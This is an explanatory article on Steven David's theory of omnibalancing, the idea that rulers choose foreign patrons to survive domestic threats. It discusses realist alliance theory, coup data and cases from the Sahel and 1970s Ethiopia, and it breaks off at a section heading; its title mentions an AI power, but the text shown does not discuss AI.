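# Omnibalancing: why rulers who fear domestic rivals align with foreign powers, and what this implies for a dominant AI power

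## What is omnibalancing, and which theory does it correct?

Omnibalancing is a theory of how leaders of developing states choose their foreign partners. The American political scientist Steven R. David argued that these leaders look for partners who can keep them in power, and that those most likely to remove them are often inside their own country, such as army officers, rival politicians, regional movements and rebels. He set out the theory in his 1991 *World Politics* article "Explaining Third World Alignment" and in his book *Choosing Sides*, published the same year. "Alignment" means a working relationship of security support between states, with or without a treaty. An alliance is narrower because it requires a formal agreement to cooperate militarily if conflict comes.

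The theory addresses cases where a government accepts help from a power that endangers its country, because that power can save the ruler. In 1833 the Ottoman sultan signed an alliance with Russia, which his empire had fought at least ten times and would fight three more times over the next 81 years. The governor of Egypt, formally an Ottoman province, had turned against the sultan and sent an army deep into Anatolia, and Russia could help stop it. In return, Russia gained influence over which foreign warships passed through the Dardanelles, the strait on the sea route to the Ottoman capital. The bargain was doubtful for the empire, but it made sense for a sultan with a rebel army on the road to his capital.

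### Balance of power, balance of threat and bandwagoning

David was correcting a realist theory. Realism is the school of international relations that starts from the absence of any world government. No police force will rescue a state under attack, so each state has to see to its own survival. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the standard modern statement of realism, concluded that states will balance, meaning that they will resist a threatening power by arming or by joining others against it. Given a choice between two coalitions, they will tend to join the weaker one, provided that their joining makes it strong enough to deter an attack. Waltz's reason, quoted in Stephen Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), is that "it is the stronger side that threatens them". In 1892, for example, republican France and autocratic Russia allied against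 Germany, whose leaders had believed such a combination impossible, as Walt recounts in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987).

The opposite of balancing is bandwagoning, which means siding with a threatening or stronger power instead of resisting it. Italy did this in June 1940, when Mussolini declared war on France after Germany had nearly defeated it. A conqueror meets more resistance with each success if states usually balance, but gains followers if they usually bandwagon. American officials in the Cold War mostly feared bandwagoning. According to Walt, they justified the long war in Vietnam partly by the worry that allies elsewhere would defect if the United States withdrew.

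Scholars disagree on what "bandwagoning" means. Waltz meant joining the stronger coalition, whereas Walt meant aligning with the source of danger, which comes close to surrender. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt's definition leaves out the usual motive, which is gain. Italy joined Germany in 1940 more for a share of the spoils than for safety from Germany. A weak government that aligns with a strong power may therefore be acting out of fear of that power or hope of gain, and David adds a third possible motive, fear of domestic rivals.

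Walt amended Waltz's theory by arguing that states balance against threat, which depends on power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. He called this balance-of-threat theory. His example is the First World War. Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9% of world industrial production at the outset, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, the coalition against Germany had 51.7%. If states simply opposed the strongest side, some of these countries should have drifted towards Germany. They stayed together because Germany's conduct made its side more dangerous, even though it was weaker. Walt concluded from a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning.

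David grouped both versions under the heading of balance of power. For his purposes, they shared the flaw of assuming that the threats that matter come from other states and that "the state" responds as one actor with one interest.

### What David changed

David's theory focuses on the leader instead of the state, so an analyst using it asks what will keep the leader in office and, quite often, alive. It distinguishes the safety of the country (national security) from the safety of the ruler and the ruling group (regime security), although people use "national security" for both. Suppose a president lets a foreign power build an air base in exchange for training and paying his bodyguard. The deal improves his regime security, but it may make the country a target in somebody else's war, and nobody outside the ruling group gains anything. An analyst who treats the deal as the state's choice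 about its own safety will struggle to explain it.

In a settled democracy, the gap between the two kinds of security is usually small enough to ignore, because a prime minister who loses office can safely return to private life. For the leaders David wrote about, losing office could mean prison or execution. Schweller quotes David's description of their environment as having an "often fatal nature".

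Once the leader is at the centre, the theory has to count every threat to his rule, internal as well as external, hence the "omni" in the name. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the generation before Waltz, had held that balancing inside a state differs fundamentally from balancing between states, because only a domestic society has a government above the contending parties. David doubted that this contrast held for much of the developing world, citing an argument by Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg that order was more common between African states than within them. He therefore revised realism more than he opposed it. He kept the central idea of balance of power, that an actor whose survival is in danger looks for strength to counter the danger, and applied it to domestic politics.

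A ruler's domestic enemies can also seek help abroad. *Overlapping Contests and Middle East International Relations* uses David's term, omnibalancing, for the choices facing regime leaders in the region. It also notes that domestic groups habitually align with regional powers against their opponents at home. These alignments make internal and external threats hard to separate, and David's third change depends on this overlap.

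That change concerns appeasement. A leader with several enemies cannot fight them all, so he may appease a lesser danger, the secondary threat, to concentrate on the one most likely to remove him, the primary threat. Suppose a superpower arms a rebel movement, and the leader cannot defeat the rebels while the weapons keep coming. If he aligns with the superpower, he gives it much of what it wanted from the rebels, and it loses its reason to supply them. He has appeased the secondary threat, the superpower, to weaken the primary one, the rebels. David interpreted Egypt's turn to the United States and Ethiopia's turn to the Soviet Union in the 1970s as this kind of balancing, though they look like capitulation to an enemy if one considers only relations between states.

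The reasoning is not specific to poor countries. In a formal analysis of appeasement, Treisman (2004) found that when fighting is costly enough, every equilibrium (an outcome from which no party gains by departing alone) includes appeasement. He cites Imperial Britain as a state that made concessions successfully, and Spain under Philip IV as one that tried to build a reputation for toughness and failed. Omnibalancing adds that a leader may be saving his strength to use against a domestic enemy.

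Omnibalancing differs from underbalancing, a term Schweller (2004) uses in *Unanswered Threats* for the broader failure of states to recognise a dangerous foreign threat or respond to it adequately. A ruler who omnibalances may leave his country underprotected, but he does so while countering a danger to himself. Underbalancing can also have other causes, such as a divided elite or a divided society, which Schweller lists alongside the government's vulnerability.

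### Why developing states

David thought the political history of these states made his corrections necessary. Many of them were young, and colonial governments had drawn their borders with little regard for who lived on either side. People often felt more loyalty to a region, a religion or an ethnic group than to the state. Governments had weak legitimacy, meaning that few citizens obeyed because they believed their rulers had a right to rule. A small group, such as one family or a circle of officers, often held power and left everyone else without a peaceful way to replace it.

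Ayoob (1991) made a related argument in the same issue of the journal. *The Security Problematic of the Third World* explained why Western scholars had come to think of security as protection from outsiders. Between 1648 and 1945, European states fought, absorbed one another and consolidated. Some twenty-five survived to 1900 as modern states, and their inhabitants increasingly identified with them. Once it was largely settled who belonged to each state, danger seemed to come from across the border. In the developing world, Ayoob argued, insecurity comes substantially from within. He cited a study he had co-edited, which found that Southeast Asian leaders were preoccupied mainly with internal threats to their state structures and regimes. There were also foreign threats, but they often became serious because of conflicts at home, which also spilled over into neighbouring states with troubles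 of their own.

Ayoob defines security narrowly, so a famine or a debt crisis counts only when it threatens to bring down the state or the people governing it. But his definition groups states and regimes together, while David's theory depends on distinguishing them, because the interesting cases are those in which one gains at the expense of the other.

Ayoob (1995), in *The Third World Security Predicament*, attributed this insecurity mainly to postcolonial countries being at an early stage of state-making, and compared them with Western Europe in its own past. His account suggests that rulers worry less about their own citizens as states mature. David put less weight on the age of the state, noting that weak legitimacy was as common in Latin America, where most states had been independent since the early nineteenth century, as in the newer states of Africa and Southeast Asia. If he was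 right, age alone does not solve the problem, and omnibalancing could continue long after decolonisation.

David's most concrete evidence that rulers had reason to fear being overthrown from within was a count of coups. Between 1945 and mid-1985, he found at least 183 successful coups and 174 failed attempts in the Third World, or almost nine a year. He called these figures conservative. Outside powers played a significant part in supporting at least 24 of the coup attempts and in efforts to suppress 14, which together make up slightly over 10% of the total.

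The small share of coups with foreign backing supports the claim that the danger was chiefly domestic, though covert backing is hard to detect and the true share may be higher. Frequent coups gave leaders good reason to fear their officers, but only evidence from particular decisions can show whether that fear influenced their choice of foreign partners.

David used the term "Third World", which during the Cold War loosely meant the countries outside the Western and Soviet camps; "developing countries" and "Global South" are more usual today. He included every country except those in Europe, the Soviet Union, China, Japan, the United States, Canada, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. The group therefore ranges from Israel and India, which have never had a coup, to countries that had one every few years. The theory fits the features David described better than it fits the label, so a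 state without those features is a poor candidate for omnibalancing wherever it is. His attention to these countries was unusual. Acharya, in *The Periphery as the Core*, complained that security studies had neglected the part of the world where the vast majority of conflicts had taken place.

### Is it really a different theory?

Schweller criticized Walt on other grounds but sided with him in this dispute. He pointed out that governments with illegitimate leaders and feeble institutions are weak states, which Walt already expected to bandwagon more than others. A leader who gives way to a lesser enemy to fight a greater one is still balancing against the most dangerous threat to survival, as Walt's theory holds. David had conceded something similar, writing that supposed bandwagoning "is really consistent with balancing behavior". Walt had also surveyed more alliances in the Middle East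 and Southwest Asia than any of his critics.

The point about survival works only if "survival" can mean the ruler's survival rather than the country's. When one general overthrows another, the country keeps its borders and its army, and usually most of its treaties. Walt's measures of threat describe foreign states, so none of them would capture the coup. Anyone who counts the first general's fall as a threat to survival accepts David's unit of analysis, the ruler. Walt's survey does not settle the matter either. By Schweller's own account, Walt studied how countries facing foreign threats responded to them, so the survey was not designed to measure how much domestic enemies influenced the choice of allies.

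Schweller's remark about weak states has more force. When a fragile government has a powerful neighbour, both theories can predict that it will yield, so such a case cannot distinguish them. The theories differ when the ruler's position at home changes but the foreign situation stays much the same. Balance-of-threat theory then gives no reason to expect a new partner, while omnibalancing allows for one. To use such a case fairly, a researcher has to establish which threat the ruler feared most, using evidence other than the alignment itself. Otherwise almost any choice of partner can pass for omnibalancing, because nearly all rulers have enemies at home.

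## How does a ruler choose a foreign partner when the main danger is at home?

In David's theory, a ruler ranks the threats to his hold on office and looks for the outside power that can most affect the gravest of them. He gives way in any quarrel with that power and offers it policy concessions, bases or votes in return for help. Few rulers reason this formally, but the theory requires only that their choices follow the same order of priorities.

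### Ranking the threats

A threat deserves a high rank if it is likely to succeed and would leave the ruler badly off. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, provides evidence on both points from a record of how the leaders of 188 countries gained and lost office between 1875 and 2004. In that period, 577 leaders lost power irregularly, mostly to coups, revolts and assassins at home, and foreign states deposed 72. Of the leaders who fell irregularly, 20% died violently, 18% went to prison and 43% went into exile within a year. Only one of the 72 deposed by foreign states died violently in that time. Among leaders who left under the normal rules, 93% went unpunished.

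When a leader is forced out, the army is most often responsible. For the years after 1918, the dataset also identifies who removed each leader, and soldiers acting without foreign support account for 256 of the 501 cases, compared with 54 for rebels. A separate count, cited in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, puts coup-related removals at 245 between 1950 and 2024. Wars have also been mostly domestic. Quirk (2014), in *Internal Threat Alliances*, reports 61 wars within states between 1990 and 2007, and eight between states.

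Some leaders who expected an invasion probably avoided removal by conceding to the foreign power's demands, so the low number of foreign removals does not show that defying a strong neighbour is safe.

The ranking also differs from ruler to ruler. Goemans and colleagues found that a leader who came to power irregularly was over three times more likely to lose it irregularly. A general who took power in a coup two years ago therefore has more reason to fear his officers than an elected president with the same foreign neighbours does.

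### Finding the power that can help

Once a ruler knows which threat is gravest, he cares less about a potential partner's overall strength than about its effect on that threat. Quirk, whose doctoral dissertation David supervised, quotes David's criterion that leaders look for the outside power "most likely to do whatever necessary to keep them in power". That power must be willing as well as able to help, and a great power can be one without being the other.

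Niger is a recent example. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commander of the presidential guard, overthrew the elected president in 2023, while the United States had more than 1,000 troops in the country. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2026), those troops withdrew under pressure from his junta, and Russian forces arrived in 2024. On 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers attacked a military base in the capital, Niamey, and moved towards the presidential palace. The junta asked for outside help. *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026) reports that Algeria sent four fighter jets, while Italian troops stationed in the city took no part. AP reported, citing analysts and diplomats, that the presidential guard subdued the mutineers with help from Africa Corps, the Kremlin-controlled force that has largely replaced the Wagner mercenary group in Africa.

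For a ruler who fears a coup, a small foreign force that will fight for him is more useful than a large garrison that will stay in its barracks. The mutiny is better evidence of how useful the Russians were to Tchiani in 2026 than of why he chose them two years earlier. He may also have wanted help against jihadist insurgents, or the popularity gained from sending Western troops home. It is unclear whether the guard would have won without the Russians.

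A patron's willingness to protect a ruler depends largely on what it would lose if he fell. In Quirk's account, a great power joins this kind of alliance because it has interests tied to the regime, such as getting access to natural resources or denying terrorists a haven. A ruler can try to create such an interest by offering a military base, but the patron may care more about the base than about him. Notte (2025) points out that Russia was not driven out of its Syrian bases after Bashar al-Assad, whom it had protected, fell in December 2024. A base gives the patron little reason to fight for the current ruler if a successor is likely to let the patron keep it.

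Patrons supply many kinds of help besides soldiers, and the value of each depends on who is trying to remove the ruler. A coup takes place mostly in the capital and can be over in hours, so the ruler needs protection in place beforehand. A popular revolt keeps crowds in the streets for days or weeks, and the outcome often depends on whether the police and army obey orders. An insurgency can last for years in parts of the country the ruler seldom visits.

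| Help from the patron | Against a coup | Against a popular revolt | Against an insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Keeps officers and guards paid, so fewer have a reason to defect | Pays for public wages and for food and fuel subsidies | Pays troops in the field and buys off local leaders |
| Arms | Help if they go to loyal units, and harm if they reach the plotters | Equip riot police, though heavy weapons are of less use | Provide the aircraft, drones and vehicles to retake territory |
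| Intelligence | Gives warning of plots among officers | Identifies organisers | Locates camps and supply routes |
| Guards | Protect the ruler with soldiers who belong to no local faction | Hold the palace but cannot clear a city | Do little outside the capital |
| Training | Builds a presidential guard separate from the army | Prepares police for crowds | Improves the army, but slowly |
| Denial of sanctuary to rebels | Deprives exiled plotters of a refuge | Hampers organisers who work from abroad | Cuts fighters off from camps and supplies across the border |

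Russia gives some African rulers help that is useful against rivals at home. President Faustin-Archange Touadéra of the Central African Republic has reportedly had Russians in his personal guard and among his advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Security Operations in Africa*. In Equatorial Guinea, Russian personnel have reportedly trained the presidential guard. These measures do little to defend either country's borders, but they make sense for a president who worries about his own officers.

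Help against one threat can make another worse. A ruler who arms his regular army to fight rebels also gives more firepower to the officers who could overthrow him, but if he keeps the army weak to protect himself, he may lose the war. The two dangers also worsen each other. The young officers behind the mutiny in Niger were reportedly frustrated by battlefield losses to Islamist militants. Drawing on his research on American support for Colombia and Afghanistan, Quirk adds that a threatened regime seldom acts as one. Its leaders may fight the rebels with a great power's help while some of their own police, soldiers or local officials make deals with the same rebels.

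A patron may send equipment for its own forces rather than the client's. When a convoy of Russian equipment arrived in Mali, the Malian army said it was there to support the national military. But sources in the capital told The Sentry (2026), an investigative organisation, that most of it was for Africa Corps' own bases and fighters. Notte found that Africa Corps had so far preferred training and routine assistance to the high-risk missions that Wagner used to take on. This caution matters a great deal to a ruler who is losing towns to rebels, but little to one who mainly fears a coup in the capital.

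Mali's rulers have been losing towns, including Kidal, in the north. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Russia’s new security order in the Sahel and its Euro-Atlantic implications* describes how Tuareg rebels and their jihadist allies took Kidal in late April 2026, reportedly using drones against the Malian army and Russia's Africa Corps. Yet the region's juntas have continued to favour Russian forces despite persistent complaints about their poor results against militants, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks. One explanation is that the juntas are omnibalancing. They value the Russians for protection in the capital and accept defeats elsewhere, even though this harms the country. But they would also keep the Russians if they had no better offer, which is plausible because Western governments cut back their help after the coups.

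### Giving way and paying

The foreign power best placed to help a ruler against his domestic enemies may itself be a secondary threat that he has to appease. It may even be arming those enemies, in which case only it can stop the supplies. In the early 1970s, Iran and the United States supported Kurdish rebels against Iraq's Baathist government, as F. Gregory Gause, a scholar of Gulf politics, recalls in an article for the Middle East Policy Council. In the Algiers Accord of 1975, Iraq accepted a border down the middle of the Shatt al-Arab, a river it had claimed almost entirely. In return, Iran stopped supporting the Kurds, and their revolt collapsed within weeks. Iraq appeased Iran without aligning with it. The episode is also weak evidence on whether rulers put themselves before their countries, because the revolt threatened Iraq's unity as well as its government.

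If rulers reward a foreign power for abandoning their enemies, other powers can gain influence by supporting a ruler's enemies and then offering to stop. A power that has stopped can also resume its support later, so the ruler may have to keep rewarding it. This is one of several ways a patron can endanger its client.

Patrons want different things from rulers in return for support. A vote is the easiest to give. In February 2023 Mali, where Wagner was fighting for the junta, joined Russia and five other states in voting against a United Nations resolution that called on Russia to leave Ukraine. Mining rights are a larger concession. Russian military intelligence has offered African governments military and diplomatic support in exchange for access to natural resources, according to RUSI's *Russia offering African governments ‘regime survival package’ in exchange for resources*. A military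 base can be an even larger commitment. By mid-2024, Russia was reportedly refurbishing one in the Central African Republic that a presidential adviser described as a future hub for up to 10,000 personnel.

Almost everything on this list belongs to the country rather than to the ruler, so the ruler can accept terms that someone bargaining for the country would find absurd.

Protection can bring foreign danger. Al-Jufairi (2026), in *War, Vulnerability & Omnibalancing*, describes a "basing paradox" in the Gulf monarchies, where American forces help deter attacks but also expose their hosts to retaliation. Qatar had invested more than $8 billion in Al Udeid Air Base, partly to tie itself more closely to the United States. After war broke out on 28 February 2026, Iran struck American assets and Gulf infrastructure, drawing the host countries into the conflict. A ruler offered protection has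 to weigh any new foreign risk against the domestic risk that the protection removes.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes this trade-off easier to see. The figures are this reference's own illustration and do not estimate any real ruler's risk.

Let h be the yearly risk that domestic rivals remove the ruler, and f the yearly risk that a foreign power does. If the two events are independent, meaning that neither changes the odds of the other, his chance of still being in office at the end of the year is (1 − h)(1 − f).

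Now suppose a strong power wants his cooperation. If he resists it, f is 1%. If he aligns with it, its help halves h, but f rises to 5%, because the power's enemies have a new reason to attack him and the power now has soldiers near his palace.

| | Domestic risk (h) of 20% | Domestic risk (h) of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Resist the strong power | 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2% | 0.98 × 0.99 = 97.0% |
| Align with it | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% | 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.1% |

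Aligning raises the endangered ruler's chance of staying in power for a year by about six percentage points and lowers the secure ruler's by about three. Both receive the same offer from the same foreign power, and only their positions at home differ. If the yearly risks stayed constant, the endangered ruler's gain would grow to 15 points over five years, with a 46% chance of lasting that long with the patron and a 31% chance without it.

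At the break-even point, both choices give the same chance of survival:

0.99 × (1 − h) = 0.95 × (1 − h/2)

This simplifies to 0.04 = 0.515h, so h is about 7.8%. The ruler is safer aligning than resisting only if h is above that level. Roughly, alignment removes half of h and adds four points of foreign risk, so the two effects balance when h is near 8%.

The more domestic risk the patron's help removes, the lower the threshold h must exceed for alignment to be worthwhile. That threshold would be 14.4% if the help removed only a quarter of the risk, and 5.3% if it removed three quarters. A ruler in moderate danger might therefore accept an offer of good guards but reject an offer of a few trainers from the same power on the same terms.

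It is doubtful that the two dangers are independent, since officers may move against the ruler when a foreign army attacks. But the ranking of the options does not depend on whether they are. If h is 20%, the ruler's chance of survival is at least 85% if he aligns and at most 80% if he resists, however closely the two dangers are linked. If h is 2%, his chance is at least 97% if he resists and at most 95% if he aligns.

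The formula leaves out everything a ruler wants besides office, such as money or the triumph of a cause. It also has no term for the country's welfare. If a foreign base draws a missile attack on a port, the damage counts only through its effect on h or f. The endangered ruler in the example can therefore serve his own purposes by aligning and still leave his citizens worse off.

### When foreigners fund the rebels

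Splitting the danger into h and f assumes that an observer can tell a domestic threat from a foreign one, which is hard when foreign powers support rebels. Suppose that, of the 20 points of domestic risk in the example, ten come from army officers and ten from rebels who depend on weapons from the strong power. If the ruler aligns with that power and it stops the deliveries, h falls to 10% even if it sends no guards. The arithmetic is the same as before, but an analyst could now describe the ruler as giving in to a foreign threat, which is what balance-of-threat theory expects of weak states.

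When Goemans and colleagues classified how leaders lost office, they counted a removal as foreign only if another state intervened directly, for instance by invading. They recorded a coup by domestic forces as an irregular loss of office even if another country was known to have orchestrated it, and they give Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran and Salvador Allende in Chile as examples. Their figure of 577 therefore includes some leaders whose overthrow was orchestrated by another country.

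Foreign support seems to be much more common for rebels than for soldiers. In the data for the years after 1918, rebels had foreign support in 11 of the 54 cases in which they removed a leader, while soldiers had it in only four of 260. David found foreign involvement more often in his count of coups and coup attempts. Still, a researcher can usually treat a coup threat as domestic with some confidence. An insurgency needs a closer look at how much of it would remain if the foreign money stopped. If the rebels could fight on for years without it, the threat is mainly domestic and a deal with their backer will bring the ruler only limited relief.

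A ruler whose domestic rivals have foreign backing can also attack the backer. Gause argues in his article for the Middle East Policy Council that Saddam Hussein went to war in 1980 and again in 1990 because he thought foreigners were trying to destabilise his regime from within. The states he suspected posed no immediate military threat in either year. He had good grounds for suspicion in 1980, when Iran's new revolutionary government was encouraging Iraqi Shia to rebel, but in 1990 he greatly exaggerated American hostility.

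Iraq appeased Iran over the Kurds in 1975 and invaded it over the Shia five years later. Fear for the regime is consistent with both decisions, so it cannot by itself explain why they differed. The most likely reason is that Iran's revolution had left its army in disorder, which made war look winnable. David's theory predicts appeasement by a ruler who cannot fight all his enemies at once, but it is less useful for predicting what a ruler will do when he believes he can.

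### What would count against the theory

Omnibalancing is useful as a theory only if it makes predictions that theories about the safety of states do not. It predicts that endangered rulers will seek help against their domestic enemies, and accept it even when it adds nothing to the country's defence. It also predicts that rulers who are secure at home will behave much as Walt described, resisting whichever foreign state most threatens them.

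Endangered rulers should also oppose a foreign state that stirs up their subjects ahead of one that merely has a stronger army. Gause found this pattern in Saudi Arabia, Syria and Jordan during the 1980s and early 1990s. Saudi Arabia supported Iraq at the start of the Iran–Iraq War because it feared that Iran's revolution would spread, even though Iraq appeared to have the military advantage. *Honoring F. Gregory Gause, III's scholarship at an Age of Upheaval* (2026) still calls his explanation of the three countries' alliances compelling, though a tribute is likely to be favorable. The Saudi choice is a problem for Waltz, who argued that states join the weaker side, but less so for Walt, who could count Iran's wish to export its revolution as a hostile intention.

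If rulers put threats at home first, some partnerships should fail to form even against a common enemy. Political Science Now's *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War* gives the example of Iran's rise, which, based on power alone, should have led Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Israel to align. They stayed apart. Their rulers disagreed about the role of Islam in politics and worried that a partner's ideas might threaten their own security at home, while the Palestinian conflict made open alignment with Israel impossible domestically. Ideology and regime security both predict this outcome, so we cannot tell from this case which of them caused it.

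The strongest evidence against David's theory would be that rulers in grave domestic danger regularly chose the partner that was best for the country but worse for themselves. These are the rulers whose choices he designed the theory to explain. Imagine a president with a restless army and a neighbour that claims one of his provinces. One power offers air defences for the border but insists that he reinstate the popular general he has just dismissed. Another offers him bodyguards and an eavesdropping service but no help with the border. The theory predicts that he will take the bodyguards.

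Such a test is fair only if both offers are real, because a ruler who accepts the only offer he has reveals nothing about his priorities. David described a tendency, so a single exception would not refute the theory. Evaluating it requires many cases and, where possible, statistical tests.

### Can any alignment pass for survival-seeking?

A sceptic will object that nothing the president does could prove the theory wrong. If he takes the bodyguards, he is obviously protecting himself. If he takes the air defences, a defender of the theory can say that losing a province would have brought him down, so he was still protecting himself. A determined analyst can always find such a connection after the event.

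Loose use of the term adds to the suspicion. The political scientist Drezner, in *How Much Omnibalancing Will There Be in 2024?*, applied it to Republicans in the US Congress, who had reasons to avoid a deal on border security and aid to Ukraine before an election. He may well have been right about their incentives, but they were not choosing a foreign protector, and members of Congress who misjudge an issue risk losing their seats rather than their lives. Used this broadly, "omnibalancing" means little more than that politicians consider domestic politics.

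To test the theory, researchers must measure the threats before they look at the leader's choice. *Omnibalancing for all* (Stutheit, 2024) states three conditions in advance: the leader faces an internal threat to his hold on power, the state faces an external threat, and the leader lacks the resources to deal with both. When all three hold, he should appease the secondary threat and concentrate on the internal one. A researcher can test this prediction by identifying leaders who meet the conditions and checking whether they acted this way. The resource condition also helps with the case of Iraq in 1980, provided that the researcher judges Saddam's resources by what he knew before the invasion and not by the eight years of war that followed.

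The danger a ruler faces at home can be measured before he picks a foreign partner, using indicators such as recent coup attempts, how much territory rebels hold, and how he came to power. The last is especially useful because no later alignment can change it, and Goemans and colleagues showed that it predicts how leaders fall. But it is a blunt measure because it doesn't distinguish between generals who seized power.

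Perception is harder to handle, because a ruler acts on the danger he believes in. Gause thinks that Gulf rulers habitually overestimate outsiders' ability to turn their subjects against them, noting that their regimes survived Nasser's Arab nationalism, the Iranian revolution and Saddam's propaganda. If a researcher measures only the real danger, a frightened but safe ruler will look like a counterexample even though he is behaving as David would expect. If the researcher relies on what the ruler feared, the evidence has to date from before the decision, such as intelligence reports or orders to move the guard. A speech he gave after signing the agreement is of little use, because by then he needed to justify it.

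The analyst also needs to set the time period before examining a case. A bargain that doubles the risk of a coup this year might still make the ruler safer ten years from now, so an analyst who chooses the period afterwards can make almost any case fit the theory.

By these standards, Niger comes closer to a real test than most of the Sahel. Tchiani had taken power by force, so he was in measurable danger before the Russians came, and he had an alternative in the American troops already there. Those troops had not saved his predecessor. Tchiani replaced them with Russians, who later helped to save him. The case would firmly support David only if one could also show that the Americans were the better partner for the country, which is disputable because the militants had remained active throughout the American deployment.

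## Do Ethiopia's and Egypt's changes of patron in the 1970s support the theory?

David tested his theory on two rulers who changed superpowers in the 1970s. Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia left the United States for the Soviet Union, and Anwar Sadat of Egypt left the Soviet Union for the United States. Each moved towards the superpower that was arming his country's main foreign enemy. The Soviet Union supplied Somalia, which claimed the Ogaden, a region of eastern Ethiopia with a largely Somali population. The United States supplied Israel, which had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the 1967 war. David read both moves as balancing against threats at home rather than as surrender.

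### The dangers Mengistu faced

The United States had armed Ethiopia for about 25 years when soldiers deposed Emperor Haile Selassie on 12 September 1974. A military committee known as the Derg took power. Mengistu, a 33-year-old major, was one of its most forceful members but did not yet lead it.

The most serious military threat was in Eritrea, a province on the Red Sea where guerrillas were fighting for independence. In *Soviet Policy in the Horn of Africa*, Remnek (1980) describes how they routed a peasant force of 40,000 that the Derg sent against them in the summer of 1976. By the spring of 1977 the guerrillas held almost all of Eritrea except the main towns, and the army's morale was failing. Sudan was helping the guerrillas and other opponents of the Derg.

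Mengistu also had enemies close at hand. The Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Party, a Marxist movement that wanted the soldiers to hand over power, tried to kill him on 23 September 1976. Disputes inside the Derg could also be deadly. Its first chairman, General Aman Andom, who wanted a peaceful settlement in Eritrea, died in November 1974 in a shoot-out with troops Mengistu had sent to arrest him. On 3 February 1977 Mengistu had Aman's successor, Teferi Bante, and six other Derg members killed, and eight days later he became chairman himself.

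*Soviet involvement in Ethiopia and Somalia, 1947-1991* (Yordanov 2012) reconstructs the Derg's search for arms from Soviet-bloc, Yugoslav and Western archives. The Derg had three possible suppliers. The United States increased its deliveries after the revolution, but by less than the Derg wanted. China provided small arms. The Soviet Union was the most reluctant, because it did not want to lose its position in Somalia and doubted that the Derg would last. The Derg asked it for weapons in April 1975 but received none. In July the Soviet ambassador, Ratanov, told Teferi that help on the scale he wanted would have to wait for closer relations, which could take fifteen years or more.

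Less than three weeks after the attempt on Mengistu's life, he and then the whole Derg asked Soviet-bloc diplomats for weapons to protect the revolution, and this time Moscow agreed.

### Which came first, the alignment or the invasion?

Ethiopia turned to Moscow before Somalia invaded the Ogaden in July 1977, according to the dates in Remnek and Yordanov. If it had turned only after the invasion, the obvious explanation would be the foreign attack, and David's theory would add little.

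| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1975 | The Derg asks Moscow for arms and gets none |
| 23 September 1976 | Mengistu survives an attempt on his life |
| October 1976 | Mengistu and the Derg ask the Soviet bloc for weapons |
| December 1976 | The Soviet Union agrees to its first arms deal, worth about $100 million |
| 3 February 1977 | Mengistu eliminates his rivals in the Derg |
| February 1977 | The United States suspends military aid, citing human rights |
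| April 1977 | The Derg expels the American military mission and ends the 1953 defence agreement |
| May 1977 | Mengistu visits Moscow and obtains a second deal, worth about $500 million |
| July 1977 | Somalia invades the Ogaden |
| 13 November 1977 | Somalia expels its Soviet advisers |
| November–December 1977 | The Soviet Union begins a large airlift, and Cuban combat troops arrive |
| March 1978 | Somalia withdraws its army |

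Ethiopia turned to Moscow before Somalia invaded, so the invasion cannot explain the alignment. The Soviet Union had committed nearly $1 billion in arms by the time the airlift began, and it had promised roughly three-fifths of that before the invasion. Ethiopia's change of patron may have helped to prompt the attack. Remnek thinks Somalia's leaders saw that they would never have a better moment, because Ethiopia was in disorder and its army was still changing from American to Soviet weapons.

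But the order of events does not rule out fear of an invasion. The Derg had complained since 1974 that American supplies left it weaker than Somalia, and by 1976 Moscow had made Somalia's army one of the most heavily equipped in sub-Saharan Africa. A leader who cared only about Ethiopia's borders would have had good reason to want Soviet arms, or at least to want Moscow to stop arming Somalia.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the internal dangers were nevertheless more pressing. Remnek judges that when the Soviet Union made its first commitments, the immediate threat to the Derg lay mainly in Eritrea and, by the spring, along the border with Sudan, rather than in the Ogaden, where guerrilla activity began only in early 1977. The aid Mengistu received in early 1977 was also useful against guerrillas and urban opponents but of little use against Somali tanks. Yordanov found that Soviet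 aid agreed in February was meant for the peasant militia, and that in March Moscow promised 7,000 small arms free of charge.

Aligning with Moscow also seemed to offer Mengistu a way to deal with Somalia without fighting it. As Somalia's supplier, Moscow looked like the power best able to restrain it, and in April 1977 Moscow apparently assured the Derg that Somalia would not attack. This resembles the appeasement in David's theory, since Mengistu could hope to neutralise a foreign enemy by joining its patron, and then use his forces at home. The plan failed because the Soviet Union had overestimated its influence over Somalia.

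It is less clear that Mengistu put himself before his country. Without Eritrea, Ethiopia would have had no coastline, so even a secure government would have wanted arms to keep the territory. Teferi, a rival whom Mengistu later had killed, had also sought Soviet weapons, so the policy cannot have come only from Mengistu's fear of such rivals. The Eritrean war was an internal threat to both Mengistu and the country, so his request for weapons does not show which mattered more to him.

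The superpowers' reactions to the killings of 3 February are better evidence on this point. The next day, Ratanov visited Mengistu and expressed satisfaction at the measures he had taken. Later that month, the new Carter administration cut off aid because of Ethiopia's human rights record. A patron that objected to killing rivals was of limited use to Mengistu if he expected to kill more of them.

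A Derg member who defected to West Germany went further and alleged that Ratanov had persuaded Mengistu to get rid of his rivals. Yordanov considers this far-fetched without explicit evidence, though he accepts that Soviet diplomats cultivated Mengistu before he took power. One diplomat met him secretly in November 1976 and offered to pass on a request for a visit to Moscow.

Mengistu's choice was partly constrained, because American help was already shrinking. The outgoing Ford administration cancelled its programme of military grants at about the time of the first Soviet deal. But in April 1977 American officials still wanted to continue military training and deliver the non-lethal aid already on its way. Mengistu closed most American operations anyway. He rejected a modest, conditional offer in favour of a much larger one from a government that approved of his conduct.

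### Survival or ideology?

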